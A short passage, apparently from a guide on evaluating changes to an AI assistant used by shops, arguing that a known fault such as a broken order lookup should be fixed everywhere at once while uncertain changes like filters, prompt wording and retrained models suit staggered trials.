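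Some fixes should not wait for a trial. Leaving a faulty order lookup unrepaired in half of the shops for comparison would needlessly expose their customers to a known fault. A staggered trial suits filters, new prompt wording and retrained models, because nobody yet knows how much these changes will help with the messages the shops actually receive.
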